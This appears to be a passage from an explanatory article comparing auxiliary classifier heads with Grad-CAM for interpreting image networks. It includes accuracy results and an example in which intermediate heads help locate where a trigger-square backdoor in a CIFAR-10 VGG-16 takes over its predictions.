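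However, the viewer has to guess what the classes have in common. Pill bottles and slide rules might share a pale colour or a long shape as well as markings, and the method has no way to check the guess. Accuracy doesn't support it either, because the branches evidently don't need groups with shared features to be useful. In experiments on smaller datasets, groups that deliberately separated similar classes worked about as well as groups that joined them, and slightly better with 10 or 20 groups.

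The gains in accuracy are fairly convincing. On ImageNet, accuracy was 75.5% without branches, 76.4% when the branches were used only in training, and 76.9% when they also contributed to the prediction. On Tiny ImageNet, a ResNet-18 with three branches reached 50.0%, while a larger ResNet-18 without branches reached 43.7%, so extra weights alone do not explain the improvement. The comparison lacks a network with the same branches trained on the ordinary class labels, which would show whether the groups matter.

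Palacio and colleagues show only two heatmap examples in the main paper and ran no test with people. Shallow-Deep Networks did not measure human understanding either, although both papers present their pictures as making the network easier to interpret.

### Choosing between heads and heatmaps

The table compares auxiliary heads with Grad-CAM applied to the final output.

| | Auxiliary heads | Grad-CAM on the final output |
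|---|---|---|
| What it explains | What a small classifier can predict from a hidden layer | Which regions the final score depends on, approximately |
| Retraining | The whole network for deep supervision, only the heads if the trunk is frozen | None |
| Effect on accuracy | Anything from a clear loss to a gain of a few points; none if the trunk is frozen | None |
| Labels | The usual class labels, or extra ones for named concepts | None |
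| How an error shows | The prediction turns from right to wrong at some depth, or the heads disagree | The map marks an unexpected region |

Deep supervision is unsuitable for understanding a network that is already in use, because it requires retraining, which produces a different network. Grad-CAM and heads trained on a frozen trunk leave the original network unchanged. Deep supervision makes sense when someone is training a network anyway and wants better accuracy, early exits, viewable masks or a concept bottleneck.

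Heatmaps and intermediate heads also show errors differently. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes a ResNet-18 that mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead. The Grad-CAM map marked only the tail, while maps for correctly classified sharks covered the whole body. A viewer would have good reason to doubt the prediction, but could not tell from the map whether the error was already present in the early layers. Intermediate heads could show that, but not which part of the shark led to the error.

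When a specific error is worth investigating, it helps to use both the intermediate heads and Grad-CAM. The heads narrow down the depth at which the prediction changes, and Grad-CAM can then show which regions matter to the final output in the layers around that depth. Confirming the cause still requires changing the image or the channels.

The Shallow-Deep Networks experiments include an example of how this could work, a VGG-16 sabotaged during training on CIFAR-10 so that it answered "dog" whenever a photograph had a small white square in the corner. It classified 92% of ordinary photographs correctly, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem. When Kaya and colleagues added the square, the fourth head still classified 87% of the photographs correctly, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final output only 12%.

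The square thus determines the predictions after the fourth head, but an engineer who did not know about it would see only that the later heads suddenly predict "dog". A Grad-CAM map for "dog" from one of the later layers might highlight the corner. Kaya and colleagues did not try this, but an engineer could easily check by covering the corner and seeing whether the network predicts the right class again.
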